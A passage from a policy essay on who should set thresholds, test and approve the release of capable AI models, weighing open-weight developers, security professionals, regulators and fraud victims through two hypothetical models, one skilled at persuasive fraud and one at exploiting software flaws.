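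### Developers of open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes the release decision once, for everyone. Nobody can later withdraw access from a small business, a foreign researcher or a defender whom a company has not approved. The Fable 5 order, which cut off every customer at once, makes this a strong argument for open weights.

The objection to letting one private organisation decide to publish a model is that nobody can withdraw it if the decision proves wrong. If a new model had a 10% chance of adding $50 million a month to fraud losses, a company that hosted it and withdrew it after two months would cause an expected loss of $10 million. If criminals could instead use a published copy for two years before something better replaced it, the expected loss would be $120 million. The benefits of openness may still be greater, but the developer has to weigh them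 before publication, when the evidence is weakest.

As Meserole warns, distillation also lets another developer publish a stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, even if the original developer carefully restricted its own release.

### Security professionals who want broad access

The security experts who signed the letter against the Fable 5 order wanted defenders to have the best tools. Meserole also argues for giving defenders advanced cyber abilities first, and points out that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government have the weakest defences.

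This is an argument for wider access, but not necessarily for letting companies choose who gets it. A public body could set the criteria for trusted access and hear appeals from people a company turns down. Companies would still check identities and monitor accounts. The professionals shouldn't have the final say, because they benefit from access and do not bear most of the losses if the model helps criminals.

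### Two imagined models

Suppose a developer has trained two models. Model A is exceptionally good at persuasive fraud but ordinary at everything else. Model B is equally persuasive and can also find and exploit previously unknown software flaws.

Amodei's plan would cover Model B but might not cover Model A, because the tests he describes concern biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. Sacks's reliance on liability is also weakest for Model A, so the two plans have the same gap even though Amodei and Sacks disagree about almost everything else. Sacks's approach would leave Model B's release to the company and the courts, even though one mistake could do enormous damage. Most security professionals would probably want Model B quickly, but would have much less use for Model A outside training exercises.

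A reasonable division of authority would look like this:

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A consumer-protection or financial regulator | A security agency, under published rules |
| Measurement | Licensed outside testers, then monitoring of actual fraud | Government and outside testers |
| Release | The company, subject to conditions such as identity checks for bulk senders | The company proposes; the agency can block |
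| Harm | The fraudster first, and the developer if it ignored clear signs of misuse | The attacker, and the developer if it was careless |

Model A does not justify a government veto if criminals can use open-weight substitutes. Conditions on its use would burden honest users much less than a ban, and the regulator could tighten them if losses rose. If the regulator waited for losses before restricting Model B, attackers might already have broken into a hospital or a power company.

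It would be better for separate bodies to set the thresholds while only the security agency could block a release. The fraud regulator would then set conditions for Model B as well as Model A, since the two are equally persuasive. There is a case for giving both models to one agency, because most real models will combine several abilities and a company should not receive contradictory orders from two regulators. But officials who spend their time on foreign intelligence services and power stations may treat stolen pensions as a minor issue. Secrecy also makes more sense for an unpatched software flaw than for a finding that a model deceives older people well.

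### The people likely to be defrauded

People at risk of fraud have very little direct say in these decisions. They can vote, complain to the police and sometimes sue, but they have no reserved place in the companies' release procedures or among METR's evaluators, and Amodei's five principles do not give them one. The security professionals had an organised group that could write to the Commerce Secretary within days, while a retired person who loses savings to someone posing as a grandchild usually has no comparable group.

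The new Congress may not change this. Stanton reports that Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, expects Democrats to regulate AI more actively but to focus on national security and on AI that can break into financial institutions and governments. Rules with that focus might not cover a model that persuades a customer to make the payment, since it doesn't break into any system.

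Banks represent victims' interests to some extent when they share the cost of fraud. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most people tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. That gives them a financial reason to press for better safeguards. Their interests still differ from their customers', because a bank may prefer to delay or refuse legitimate payments.

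Consumer groups, small businesses and organisations for older people could have seats on the body that sets the fraud threshold. Without knowing how to test a model, they could judge how many extra losses are acceptable in return for cheaper translation, writing help and customer service, which the people they represent also use. They could also ask the testers to include the scams their members report. For their participation to matter, the company would have to publish the test results before release, and the regulator would have to give reasons if it ignored their advice.
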